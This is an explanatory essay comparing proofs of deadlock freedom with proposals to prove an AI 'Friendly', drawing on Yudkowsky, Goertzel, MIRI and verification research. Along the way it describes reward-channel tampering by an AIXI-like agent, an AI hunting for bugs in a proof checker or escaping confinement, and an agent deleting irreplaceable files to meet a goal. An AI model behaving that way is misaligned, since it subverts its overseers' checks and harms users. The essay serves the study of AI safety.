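# Can a program be proved never to be unfriendly? Friendly AI and formal verification

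## The question, and how a program is proved free of deadlock

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a program satisfies a precisely stated property. Unlike testing, a proof covers every run the model allows, including runs nobody thought to try. Engineers have long used such proofs to rule out deadlock, a state in which every process (a part of a program that runs alongside other parts) is waiting for another, so none can take a step.

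Engineers can prove that certain programs never deadlock, and an AI is a program, so perhaps somebody could prove that an AI will never be unfriendly. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a present-day version of this argument in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes a formal statement of what the code should do, an AI writes both the code and a proof that the code does it, and another program checks the proof. The code and proof may both be too long for anyone to read, but Tegmark says that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and that the checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

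The word "unfriendly", in this sense, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who coined the term "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term applies whatever the system's internal design, and even to systems far more capable than any human. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile. Yudkowsky discusses a sceptic's example of a machine that is given a mathematical problem, turns the Solar System into computing hardware to solve it, and exterminates humanity in the process.

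### States, runs and properties

A proof about a program starts from a model of it. A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment, giving the value of every variable and the point each process has reached in its code. A *transition* is a single step the program allows from one state to another. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and proceeds by transitions. A state is *reachable* if some run contains it.

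A *specification* states precisely what a system must or must not do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) expresses this idea in terms of properties. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. (The paper treats every run as infinite, so a run that ends repeats its last state forever.) Many useful requirements fit this definition. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a LessWrong essay, says a piece of C code could come with proofs that nobody can exploit it by overflowing a memory buffer and that it never runs two motors at once in opposite directions.

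A *safety property* has the form "this never happens". In Alpern and Schneider's definition, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P, so that stretch is enough to refute P. A *liveness property* has the form "this eventually happens". Every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that lies in P, so no finite stretch can refute P. Termination is the standard example, because however long a program has been running, it might still stop. Alpern and Schneider list deadlock freedom among the safety properties.

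They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If somebody manages to express "never unfriendly" as a set of runs, it will split in the same way, and the liveness part may matter more than the word "never" suggests. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport shows why in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of his tutorial on the specification language TLA+. His example is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never execute the same critical section of code at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this trivially. An AI that never acted would likewise satisfy most lists of forbidden actions, but it would fail the half of Yudkowsky's definition that requires benefit.

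Safety and liveness call for different proofs. For liveness one usually finds a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink for ever. For safety one finds an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step the system can take. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* (2002), give the rule in three formulas. Let Init describe the initial states, Next the allowed steps, and I the thing to be proved, for instance "this is not a bad state". The prover looks for a statement Inv such that

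- Init ⇒ Inv (it holds at the start),
- Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′ (if it holds before a step, it holds after the step),
- Inv ⇒ I (wherever it holds, so does I).

The rule requires reasoning only about single states and pairs of neighbouring states, so a short proof can cover infinitely many runs without following any of them from beginning to end. Yudkowsky had this form of reasoning in mind when he proposed, in *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), to define friendliness as an invariant that a self-improving program provably obeys.

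### Two processes and two locks

In a model of this kind, a deadlock is a state that some run can reach and no transition leaves. Steps that change nothing do not count as leaving, as Lamport explained to a TLA+ user in Yihao's thread *Question about some concepts* (2018). A program that is supposed to finish also ends in such a state, so its verifier has to treat the proper ending separately. This complication does not arise in the example below, whose processes run forever.

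Two processes, A and B, share two locks. Only one process can hold a given lock at a time. Process A takes lock 1, then lock 2, then releases both in one step and starts again. Process B does the same but takes lock 2 before lock 1. The pair (a, b) means that A holds a locks and B holds b locks.

| State | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A takes lock 1, giving (1, 0); B takes lock 2, giving (0, 1) |
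| (1, 0) | A takes lock 2, giving (2, 0); B takes lock 2, giving (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | B takes lock 1, giving (0, 2); A takes lock 1, giving (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | A releases both, giving (0, 0) |
| (0, 2) | B releases both, giving (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | none |

The system can reach only these six states. The remaining combinations, such as (2, 1), would need both processes to hold the same lock. In (1, 1), process A holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2, while B holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1. That state has no successor, so the program can deadlock. A tester might run the program for weeks without seeing the deadlock, because it occurs only if the steps happen in an unlucky order.

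If B also takes lock 1 first, the state (1, 1) is unreachable because both processes would have to hold lock 1. Five reachable states remain. From (0, 0), either process can take lock 1. From (1, 0) or (0, 1), the process that holds lock 1 can take lock 2, and from (2, 0) or (0, 2), it can release both. Every reachable state has a successor, which proves that the repaired program never deadlocks.

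The repair also works for many more than two processes. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) identifies four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock over resources. Tasks have exclusive control of the resources they hold, they keep them while waiting for more, the resources cannot be taken from them by force, and the tasks form a circle in which each holds something the next one requests. Ruling out any one of these conditions prevents deadlock, and a fixed order of locks rules out the circle. The course notes for Temple University's *CIS 307* give the exact rule. Resources are numbered from 1 to r, and a process that holds one resource may not request another with a lower number. This also assumes that no process requests a lock it already holds.

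Suppose, for contradiction, that processes P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ wait in a circle: P₁ waits for a lock that P₂ holds, P₂ for a lock that P₃ holds, and so on until Pₙ, which waits for a lock that P₁ holds. Let wᵢ be the number of the lock for which Pᵢ waits. Process P₂ holds lock w₁ and has requested lock w₂, so the rule gives w₁ < w₂. The same reasoning gives w₂ < w₃, and so on up to wₙ₋₁ < wₙ. But P₁ holds lock wₙ and has requested lock w₁, so wₙ < w₁. Together these inequalities give w₁ < w₂ < … < wₙ < w₁, which is impossible because no number is smaller than itself, so the processes cannot wait in a circle.

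A deadlock would need such a circle. Suppose every process is waiting for a lock that another process holds. A path that goes from each process to the holder of the lock it is waiting for must eventually return to a process it has already visited, because there are finitely many processes. The rule prevents such circles, so no system that obeys it can deadlock over its locks, however many processes it has.

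The theorem applies only when its premises hold, and real systems do not always satisfy them. Coffman and colleagues describe a part of IBM's OS/360 operating system that started the steps of each job and acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order. This prevented certain deadlocks between job steps. But tasks could also queue for resources through two other facilities, ENQ and DEQ, which did not enforce the order. By using or misusing these facilities, tasks could make requests that the rule forbids and create a circular wait, even though the theorem was correct.

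Even "deadlock" takes some care to define. Coffman and colleagues point out that while two tasks are stuck, others may carry on if they do not need the same resources. The system then still has successor states, so a search for states without one would miss the deadlock. (The lock-order proof covers this case, since it excludes every circle, however small.) Lamport notes a further meaning, which he calls confusing. In work on mutual exclusion, "deadlock freedom" requires that whenever some process is trying to enter its critical section, some process eventually gets in. This is a liveness property, and it also excludes livelock, where processes keep taking steps but none gets in. An engineer has to choose among these meanings, but each can be written in one line of mathematics.

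### Searching the states and proving without a search

The table of six states is a small example of *model checking*, which verifies a property by systematically searching all reachable states of a finite model. A computer does the search, and when it finds a violation it can print the run that leads to it. The result holds only for the model searched. In *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+*, Merz (2025) uses a teaching example in which producers put items into a buffer and consumers take them out. A process that finds the buffer full or empty goes to sleep, and each successful operation wakes one sleeper. The model checker finds no deadlock when the buffer has room for one item and there is one producer and one consumer, but it finds a deadlock when a second consumer is added.

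The failure begins when both consumers find the buffer empty and sleep. The producer adds an item, which wakes the first consumer, then finds the buffer full and sleeps. The first consumer takes the item, and its signal happens to wake the second consumer instead of the producer. Both consumers find the buffer empty again and sleep, leaving no process awake to wake the others. An engineer who had checked only the smaller version would have correctly found it free of deadlock and missed this failure in the larger one.

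The number of possible states grows rapidly in larger versions, a problem called *state explosion*. Ten processes with three local states each have up to 59,049 joint states; twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. Ron Pressler's essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* collects the theoretical results behind this. For a fixed property, the computation needed for model checking grows in proportion to the number of states, and a program of about 30 lines can already have a large and irregular state space. Lamport and colleagues ran into this limit when they used TLC, the model checker for TLA+, to check the protocol that kept memory consistent between processors in an Alpha multiprocessor. The largest versions they could feasibly check had three processors, one line of cache memory, two data values and about 12 million reachable states. The largest search TLC had completed at the time covered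 about 900 million states.

*Deductive proof* avoids the enumeration by reasoning about all states at once, usually with an invariant. The difficulty is then finding the right one. In all five states of the repaired lock program, at most one process holds locks, but the second formula of the rule fails for this statement. If B holds only lock 2, the statement is true, yet A can take lock 1 and make it false. No run ever reaches that state, but the statement does not exclude it. A stronger statement, that any process holding a lock holds lock 1, excludes the state and remains true after every step. Since at most one process can hold lock 1, no other process can hold lock 2, and the holder can always go on to take lock 2 or release both.

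*Constraint-Based Deadlock Checking of High-Level Specifications* (2011) shows the same thing happening with a small model in Event-B, a language for designing systems in stages. Model checking found a deadlock, then found none after the model was corrected. But a constraint solver searched for any state that satisfied the stated invariant and allowed no event, and it found one in which a certain set was empty. Adding to the invariant that a particular number always belongs to that set removed the problem.

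Tools can automate much of this work. *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP* (2018) expresses deadlock freedom as the requirement that whenever a machine is at rest, there is at least one event it does not refuse. For an example machine called GasAnalysis, the proof assistant Isabelle reduced this requirement to three goals, and an automatic tool proved each one. Such automation can also fail on correct programs. *A Pattern-based deadlock-freedom analysis strategy for concurrent systems* (2022) uses the example of a deadlock-free system in which processes elect a leader. It reports that earlier methods that generate invariants automatically could not prove this system free of deadlock, because the invariants were too weak. Those methods are *sound*, meaning that they never certify a program that lacks the property, but they are not *complete*, because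 they fail to certify some programs that have it. The pattern-based method succeeds on the example, but the user may have to describe the design pattern the system follows.

Research on communication networks shows how hard it can be to rule out deadlock. In a wormhole network, a message travels through the switches as a train of small pieces, so it can occupy several channels while its head waits for the next one. Messages can then block each other in a circle. *Formal verification of a deadlock detection algorithm* (2011) describes earlier attempts to determine which of these networks are free of deadlock. In 1995 Duato published a necessary and sufficient condition for deadlock freedom, with a complex proof that many of his peers found hard to follow. In 2010 Taktak and colleagues published an algorithm that was meant to detect deadlocks in polynomial time, meaning that its running time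 would grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

Meanwhile, the researchers were formally proving a condition of their own, and in doing so they found a subtle discrepancy in Duato's theorem. They also proved that deciding deadlock freedom in these networks is co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm could therefore be correct in every case only if P = NP, which is an open question, and they concluded that the 2010 algorithm had flaws. They wrote a new algorithm and proved it correct in ACL2, a theorem prover that checks each step by machine. Formal proof had exposed the discrepancy in Duato's theorem fifteen years after its publication, in a field where everyone agreed on what a deadlock was.

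### Verification and validation

All of this is *verification*, which means proving that a model of the program satisfies the specification. *Validation* is the separate task of checking that the specification describes what people want. A proof against the specification cannot do this, because it takes the specification as given.

Lamport and colleagues tried to prove by hand that an earlier Alpha protocol implemented the official memory model, a description of how memory should behave. They found two mismatches. One was a bug, a wrong entry in a table. The other was an error in the memory model, which was changed as a result. Logic could show that the protocol and the specification disagreed, but people who knew what the machine was for had to decide which was wrong.

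Engineers also make mistakes when they turn prose into formulas. In the later project, where the TLA+ text described the protocol itself, the team found about 70 nontrivial errors in that text, most of them from translating the informal description. TLC found about 90 per cent of the errors, but only because the engineers also had a definite idea of how the protocol should behave.

Alpern and Schneider concede at the end of their paper that it would be naive to hope for a proof that their definitions of safety and liveness are correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. For deadlock, the formula is close to what people want, and few would dispute that a program in which nothing can move has gone wrong. Yudkowsky saw that friendliness would be different. In the 2005 message he wanted to verify the invariant against the programmers as well as the code against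 the invariant, and he wrote that he was still trying to work out how.

### What the argument needs

Proving a program friendly by the same method would require a definition of friendliness, a faithful model and a feasible proof. For the lock program, a deadlock is defined as a state without a successor, the model consists of two processes and two locks, and the proof takes a paragraph.

The definition has to classify every possible run of the system as acceptable or unacceptable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviour is Friendly, and that he had not answered the question himself beyond a few commonsense remarks.

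A faithful model has to include everything the definition mentions. A programmer can completely describe the processes and locks involved in deadlock, but harm involves people, so a proof that an AI never causes harm needs a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings as well as its code. Even in OS/360, where the designers controlled the whole operating system, the fixed order did not govern every way tasks could request resources.

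A feasible proof is one that somebody can find and check with the time and computing power available. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides such questions for every possible program, but it leaves open proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that no procedure settles every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Proofs about particular programs can still be very hard to produce. Lamport and colleagues spent about seven months on proofs for two parts of one protocol's invariant and finished only one. Pressler gives a program of about ten lines, using nothing harder than subtraction, that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers is false, so a proof that it never crashes would prove the conjecture. He argues that people must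 deal with whatever complexity the computer cannot. He adds that people who succeed with deductive proof usually write the program and proof together, rather than verifying a finished program, and often limit the program severely so that a proof will be possible.

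## What the proponents of Friendly AI proposed to prove

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the first full account of Friendly AI, set a standard for behaviour. It illustrates perfect behaviour with an imagined planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes fewer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side is safer. Because the right action depends on facts the programmers may not know, they cannot write down in advance what the AI should do in every situation.

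Yudkowsky also wanted protection against mistakes in the definition of friendliness. He thought a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about which action was Friendly, and that even a real one should be sensitive to what its programmers intended. This is hard to combine with formal verification, which checks a program against a fixed specification, including any mistakes in it. An AI that rightly departed from a bad definition would fail verification. The specification could instead refer to the programmers' intentions, but then somebody would have to state mathematically what an intention is and how a machine can discover it.

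### Friendliness as an invariant

By January 2005, Yudkowsky was asking for a technical guarantee. He wanted a model of the AI precise enough to assign almost all its probability to Friendly outcomes, given the starting code and data and chips that behaved as their designer described. The model would allow for some hardware errors, and no single flipped bit should be able to destroy the system. The AI would then verify its own code against the model. He proposed an invariant as the technical definition of Friendliness, and it had to hold for a "recursively self-improving optimizer", a program that pursues a goal and repeatedly rewrites itself to pursue it better.

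An ordinary invariant proof checks every step the program can take, and for the two processes and two locks those steps fit in a small table. A self-improving program can also replace its own code, so the proof has to cover code that nobody has written yet. One approach is to build the checking into the invariant. Suppose version 0 chooses its actions by some criterion G, and installs a new version only after proving that the new version has both of these features. If the proof is correct, version 1 also uses G and also checks its successor, so version 2 does too, and so on for any number of rewrites. (Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes this harder than it looks.)

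Yudkowsky saw that such a theorem could be true but useless. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. Suppose somebody builds a physical, self-improving version and proves that it will always keep the goal of maximising its "reward channel". The programmers intend this to mean a big green button attached to the machine. But the AI might make the channel refer to an internal counter instead, which is much easier to increase and would still match the formal definition.

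Let r be the number the program reads as its reward and b the number of times somebody has pressed the button. The programmers care about b, but the theorem is about r. They assumed that r = b because it was true of the machine they built. They could try to add r = b to the invariant, but proving it would require a model of the button, the wiring and anything that could tamper with them. Even that would not be enough, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an AIXI working exactly as Hutter specified would rearrange everything within its reach to keep its reward at the maximum, with no regard for human lives.

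He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving optimiser can provably stay within.
2. Given an invariant, design an optimiser that proves that it follows it.
3. Devise a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Designing the optimiser is the task most like proving a program free of deadlock. Yudkowsky allowed its proof to be conditional, for instance on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Translating an intention is validation, which he hoped to make partly formal. His framework would describe the programmers' fallible thinking as part of the process that produced the AI, and the AI would examine that whole process and report anything a person would call a mistake. (His sample intention, to implement the collective volition of humankind, is an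 early form of what he called extrapolated volition.)

For this part he would have settled for a probability of, say, 90 per cent. A flawless proof about the code would then still leave a one-in-ten chance that the programmers had proved the wrong thing. The fourth problem, intending something good, is not mathematical.

### The computer-chip argument

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains why he thought proof suited self-improving AI. When he announced the chapter, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

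The chapter answers the common objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its code and remove any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's goals does not give one a reason to do so. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people do not die. An AI might still damage its goals by accident while trying to improve itself, so he turned to the way engineers verify computer chips.

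Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers want a proof that its design is correct. A theorem-proving program cannot find the whole proof alone, because the number of possibilities it must search grows exponentially. People cannot reliably check billions of steps. So an engineer chooses the next lemma (an intermediate result), a complex program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. Yudkowsky wrote that length does not weaken such a proof, so people can trust ten billion steps as much as ten. An AI with a similar combination of abilities might keep its goals stable through a very large number of rewrites.

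Suppose a person checking a proof has a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of checking n steps without a mistake is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. For ten steps this is 99.999 per cent, but over ten billion steps the person would make about 10,000 mistakes. The same calculation applies to an AI that relies on tests when it rewrites itself. If each rewrite has a one-in-10,000 chance of damaging the AI's goal, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites.

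Formal proof removes this accumulation of risk. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are valid, every correctly checked conclusion is true, however many steps led to it. Yudkowsky qualified this in a September 2005 mailing-list message, included in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, where he worked.) He wrote that proof does not give certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, the individual steps are not independent sources of failure.

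This is correct about deduction, but a checker is also a physical machine running a program. A longer check gives hardware more time to fail, but engineers can counter this by repeating the check on separate machines. A bug in the checker is more serious, because every machine running the same checker will have it. The bug may never matter to an honest engineer, but a capable AI searching for anything the checker will accept might find it. In a 2013 discussion, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said he would not care what had produced a proof, as long as it was not a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement.

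A proof also doesn't make its premises any more certain. Suppose a proof about an AI's effects relies on 50 independent assumptions about the world, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is only about 61 per cent, even if every step of the proof is correct. Chip designers face less of this uncertainty because everyone agrees what multiplication is and the proof concerns only the circuit. For an AI that acts among people, most of the uncertainty is in the assumptions.

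The comparison with chips also depends on how people build the system. Yudkowsky (2006) noted in a draft of the chapter that Rice's theorem does not stop engineers from building chips that reliably multiply, because they choose designs they can understand. Likewise, a civil engineer only needs to design one bridge that will certainly carry 30-ton vehicles, with some margin, and does not need to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry them.

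By this standard, Yudkowsky considered the main AI techniques of the time unsuitable. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, were opaque. Evolutionary programming, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that do best, could produce code that did what its designers asked but also did something else. His Friendly AI had to improve itself repeatedly while preserving its goal precisely. He feared that the field would end up with powerful, mature techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work. The leading systems have since been built with neural networks, so the chip argument applies to a kind of AI that nobody has built.

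Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *philosophical failure*, people build the wrong thing, so it would help nobody even if it worked. In a *technical failure*, the system does not work as its makers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about a neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 100 photographs, and it correctly classified another 100 they had held back. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story may be apocryphal, as he could find no first-hand report.

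A proof would not have helped these researchers without a better specification. They could have proved that the network classified all 200 photographs correctly, but to prove that it detected tanks, they would have needed a mathematical description of which images contain tanks.

### Proving what the AI is trying to do

In the essay "Knowability of FAI", Yudkowsky hoped to prove only that, if the transistors in a chip work as they should, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". The theorem would cover how the AI searches for actions and would not guarantee their results. He acknowledged that cosmic rays might hit the transistors in just the wrong places and overwrite the program with an evil one, which no theorem about the code could rule out.

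In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why it would be difficult to prove how an AI will behave. The designers of a toaster can imagine what will happen inside it, but an AI that works across thousands of unfamiliar situations will take actions that nobody has imagined. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, since that would have required them to play as well as it did. But they were justified in expecting its moves to lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that people must verify what a general AI is trying to do, because they cannot verify that it behaves safely in every setting.

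This makes the modelling much easier, because a proof about aims can leave out the AI's surroundings and cover only the program and the chip, which engineers can describe completely. It also answers much of an objection from Stan Franklin, a computer scientist who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When an interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Franklin replied that proofs occur only in mathematics. He was right that no theorem applies to the world without assumptions, as the designers of OS/360 learned when tasks bypassed their ordering of resources. But the computation a chip is designed to perform is a mathematical object, so people can prove theorems about it, and engineers have separate, physical evidence that real chips perform that computation.

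A proof about an AI's aims does not establish friendliness in the 2001 sense, which concerned behaviour. An AI that provably always chooses the treatment it expects to save the most patients may still kill thousands of them, without violating the theorem, if it has a false belief about a drug. To conclude that good aims will produce good results, one must also assume that the AI understands the world well enough and that its criterion captures what people want.

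Even with this change, the proof needs a definition of "try to be Friendly". The definition must include the complete criterion by which the AI chooses actions, how it learns about the world from experience, and how it recognises which parts of what it has learned matter to its goal. For example, a program that is supposed to protect people has to identify them within a model of the world it built itself. This is the reward-channel problem again, since the proof would refer to whatever the program classifies as a person. If the AI also learns its values from people, a proof can cover the learning procedure but cannot guarantee that the values it learns are good.

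### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, criticised the programme in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He used the name "Scary Idea" for what he understood to be the Singularity Institute's view that building advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably end the human race. He rejected this claim and doubted that anyone could produce such a design.

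Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for the danger of AGI and had to assemble one himself. In his version, a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, human values are fragile, and an AGI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. But he thought that human values were fairly robust, and that runaway self-improvement was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

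Some of his doubts about feasibility resemble Franklin's. He wrote that real computers are physical objects and that people's understanding of physics changes radically from time to time, so a revision might make the proof irrelevant. This objection is stronger against proofs about outcomes than against proofs about aims. A proof about aims requires only that the chip behave as specified, and old chips have kept multiplying numbers correctly after new theories of physics appeared.

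Goertzel also argued that "safety" and "Friendliness" are too vague to turn into a precise goal, and that people grasp human values largely through experience and empathy. Yudkowsky had already listed translating intentions as one of his four problems, so the two agreed that it was unsolved but disagreed about what to do next. Goertzel expected an AGI to learn values best by interacting with people, and he conceded that this process does not lend itself to guarantees.

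Goertzel's remaining objection was about computing power. He suspected any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would have to be unpredictable to some degree. The chess example partly answers this, since programmers can know a system's aim without knowing its next move. But it does not show that the aim will stay fixed in a system made of approximations and shortcuts, which was what Goertzel doubted. He thought his own GOLEM design might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical. He still believed it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

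Goertzel proposed building modest systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics as well as their intelligence, and developing a theory from the results. Whether that is safer than waiting for a proof depends largely on whether early systems show warning signs before they become dangerous.

### The meanings of "provably Friendly"

Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what they meant by "provably." The word could refer to at least four kinds of theorem, some of which would establish more than others.

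| What somebody proves | What the proof assumes | How people could still come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI never leads to harm | A definition of harm, a model of the world and working hardware | The definition or the model is wrong |
| The AI always chooses actions by a stated criterion | Working hardware | The criterion is bad, or the AI has false beliefs |
| Every rewrite preserves the AI's goal | Working hardware and consistent axioms | The goal was bad from the start |
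| One component meets its specification | The component receives the inputs its designers expected | Another part of the system causes the harm |

The phrase also doesn't specify who proves what to whom. Programmers might prove a theorem about the AI before they switch it on. An AI might prove to itself that a rewrite is safe, using an argument that no person could follow. Or it might give people a proof of its own friendliness, which they would have to check without trusting the AI. Tegmark's short proof checker would be useful for this.

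Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, tried to clear up the confusion in the 2013 MIRI article that contains the September 2005 message. He wrote that nobody can build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because people can never be completely certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything they care about, or that the proof contains no errors. Both problems had already appeared in "provably secure" cryptography. He expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a great deal of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. He still thought proofs were worth having, because they give more confidence than people could otherwise have.

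According to Muehlhauser, MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people often took it to promise a complete guarantee. He could find no place where Yudkowsky had used it, and thought that if Yudkowsky had, he had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. In October 2014 Muehlhauser added passages that a reader had sent him. In one, from October 2008, Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. In another, from December 2008, he described self-modifications that were provably correct or provably not catastrophic as part of the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI. Critics therefore had some reason to think proof was central to the plan, even if they were wrong about what Yudkowsky wanted to prove.

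According to Muehlhauser, MIRI's message was that an AI proved correct might work, and one without such a proof definitely would not. The uncertainties he described support "might", but "definitely" would require showing that testing, oversight and every other source of evidence must fail. His article also does not require a proof of the whole system. He suggested that early AGIs might have several layers of control, with only the top layer designed for formal proof.

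In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky why he did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said that he did trust them within their limits. If 1,000 trials were independent draws from the same barrel and all succeeded, he would accept that the next had less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. But he said this reasoning did not apply to 10,000 successes in simulation followed by one attempt in the real world, because the conditions were different. A system that became superintelligent would enter conditions that nobody could test beforehand, and any change it made to its own code could be a critical failure. He would have accepted a 99.999 per cent guarantee, but he did not believe that statistical testing could provide even 90 per cent.

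A proof can cover untested conditions, but only those its model includes. Muehlhauser therefore described combining statistical tests for some parts, proofs of certain properties and spare hardware in case of faults. Yudkowsky would accept a statistically trained vision system inside a Friendly AI if it supplied information and did not make decisions. He wanted the greatest rigour wherever the AI could modify itself. Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to build safety in from the beginning, and thought they could add it later with more technical work.

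By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer presented proof as the condition for going ahead. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, write that they are not demanding mathematical proof that things will go well, since nobody can meet that standard in real life and meeting it would probably not be worth it. They add that real transistors differ from mathematically perfect ones, and that comforting proofs do not always matter much in practice. They accept that society should take justified risks. They object to building superintelligence with current methods because developers would be growing a system whose drives relate only loosely to what its operators intend, which they expect to end in disaster by default.

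## Why unfriendliness is harder to define than deadlock

Freedom from deadlock and freedom from unfriendliness have the same logical form. Write □P for "P holds in every state of every run". The two guarantees are then

- □¬Deadlocked
- □¬Unfriendly

and the difference in difficulty comes from the two predicates, the conditions that a state either meets or does not. The one for deadlock fits on a line:

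Deadlocked(s) ⇔ there is no state t ≠ s such that Next(s, t)

Next describes the steps the program allows, so the right-hand side refers only to the program. Anyone with the code and the state can work out whether the predicate holds, and two people who do so correctly will agree. Nobody has a comparable definition of Unfriendly(s), which would have to mention several things that a program's state does not contain.

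### What the definition has to mention

Harm happens to people and their belongings, which are outside the program. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up to tape. If the files had been on tape, the same deletion would have done little harm, even if the agent's code and memory were identical. The predicate therefore needs a second argument, Unfriendly(s, w), where w describes the world, including the tapes and what the user cannot replace.

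A machine may have the relevant facts and still fail to connect them. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-operating AI agents on tasks where the harm is apparent from the screen but not from the user's request. When the testers added one sentence describing the hazard to the request and left the pages on the screen unchanged, the rate of harmful actions fell by 16.3 to 80.7 percentage points across ten configurations of general models.

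Harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two patients take the same medicine and die. One would have died of the disease anyway, while the other would have recovered without treatment. The medicine harmed only the patient who would have recovered, but the record of events is the same for both. A property, in Alpern and Schneider's sense, is a set of runs, so it cannot distinguish between two identical runs. A modeller can avoid this by adding a hidden variable to the state for what would have happened to each patient without treatment, but the proof then depends on something nobody can observe.

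Omissions also make unfriendliness hard to define. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a well-known example in which Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. It sounds less odd if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every past season. The classification of AI agent harms in *AgentDoG* (2026) includes inaction and missed opportunities when an agent fails at its intended function. A deadlocked process also fails to act, but its code specifies what it was supposed to do next.

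A deadlock is visible in the state where it occurs, whereas harm may appear years later, and later events may make up for it. An AI managing a pension fund might lose half the money in its first year and recover it over the next twenty. If "unfriendly" means leaving people worse off on balance, and the future has no end, then no finite part of a run can prove the AI unfriendly, because things might still improve. Friendliness is then not a safety property. If "unfriendly" means causing any loss at any time, friendliness is a safety property, but hardly any fund manager could meet it. Somebody has to choose a period and decide how much weight to give later losses relative to earlier ones. Economists and philosophers have long argued about this choice as it affects future generations.

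People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. Engineers who use "deadlock" in different senses can pick one and rename the other without losing anything. People who disagree about euthanasia cannot settle the matter that way, because they disagree about what the doctor should do.

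### A program that does nothing

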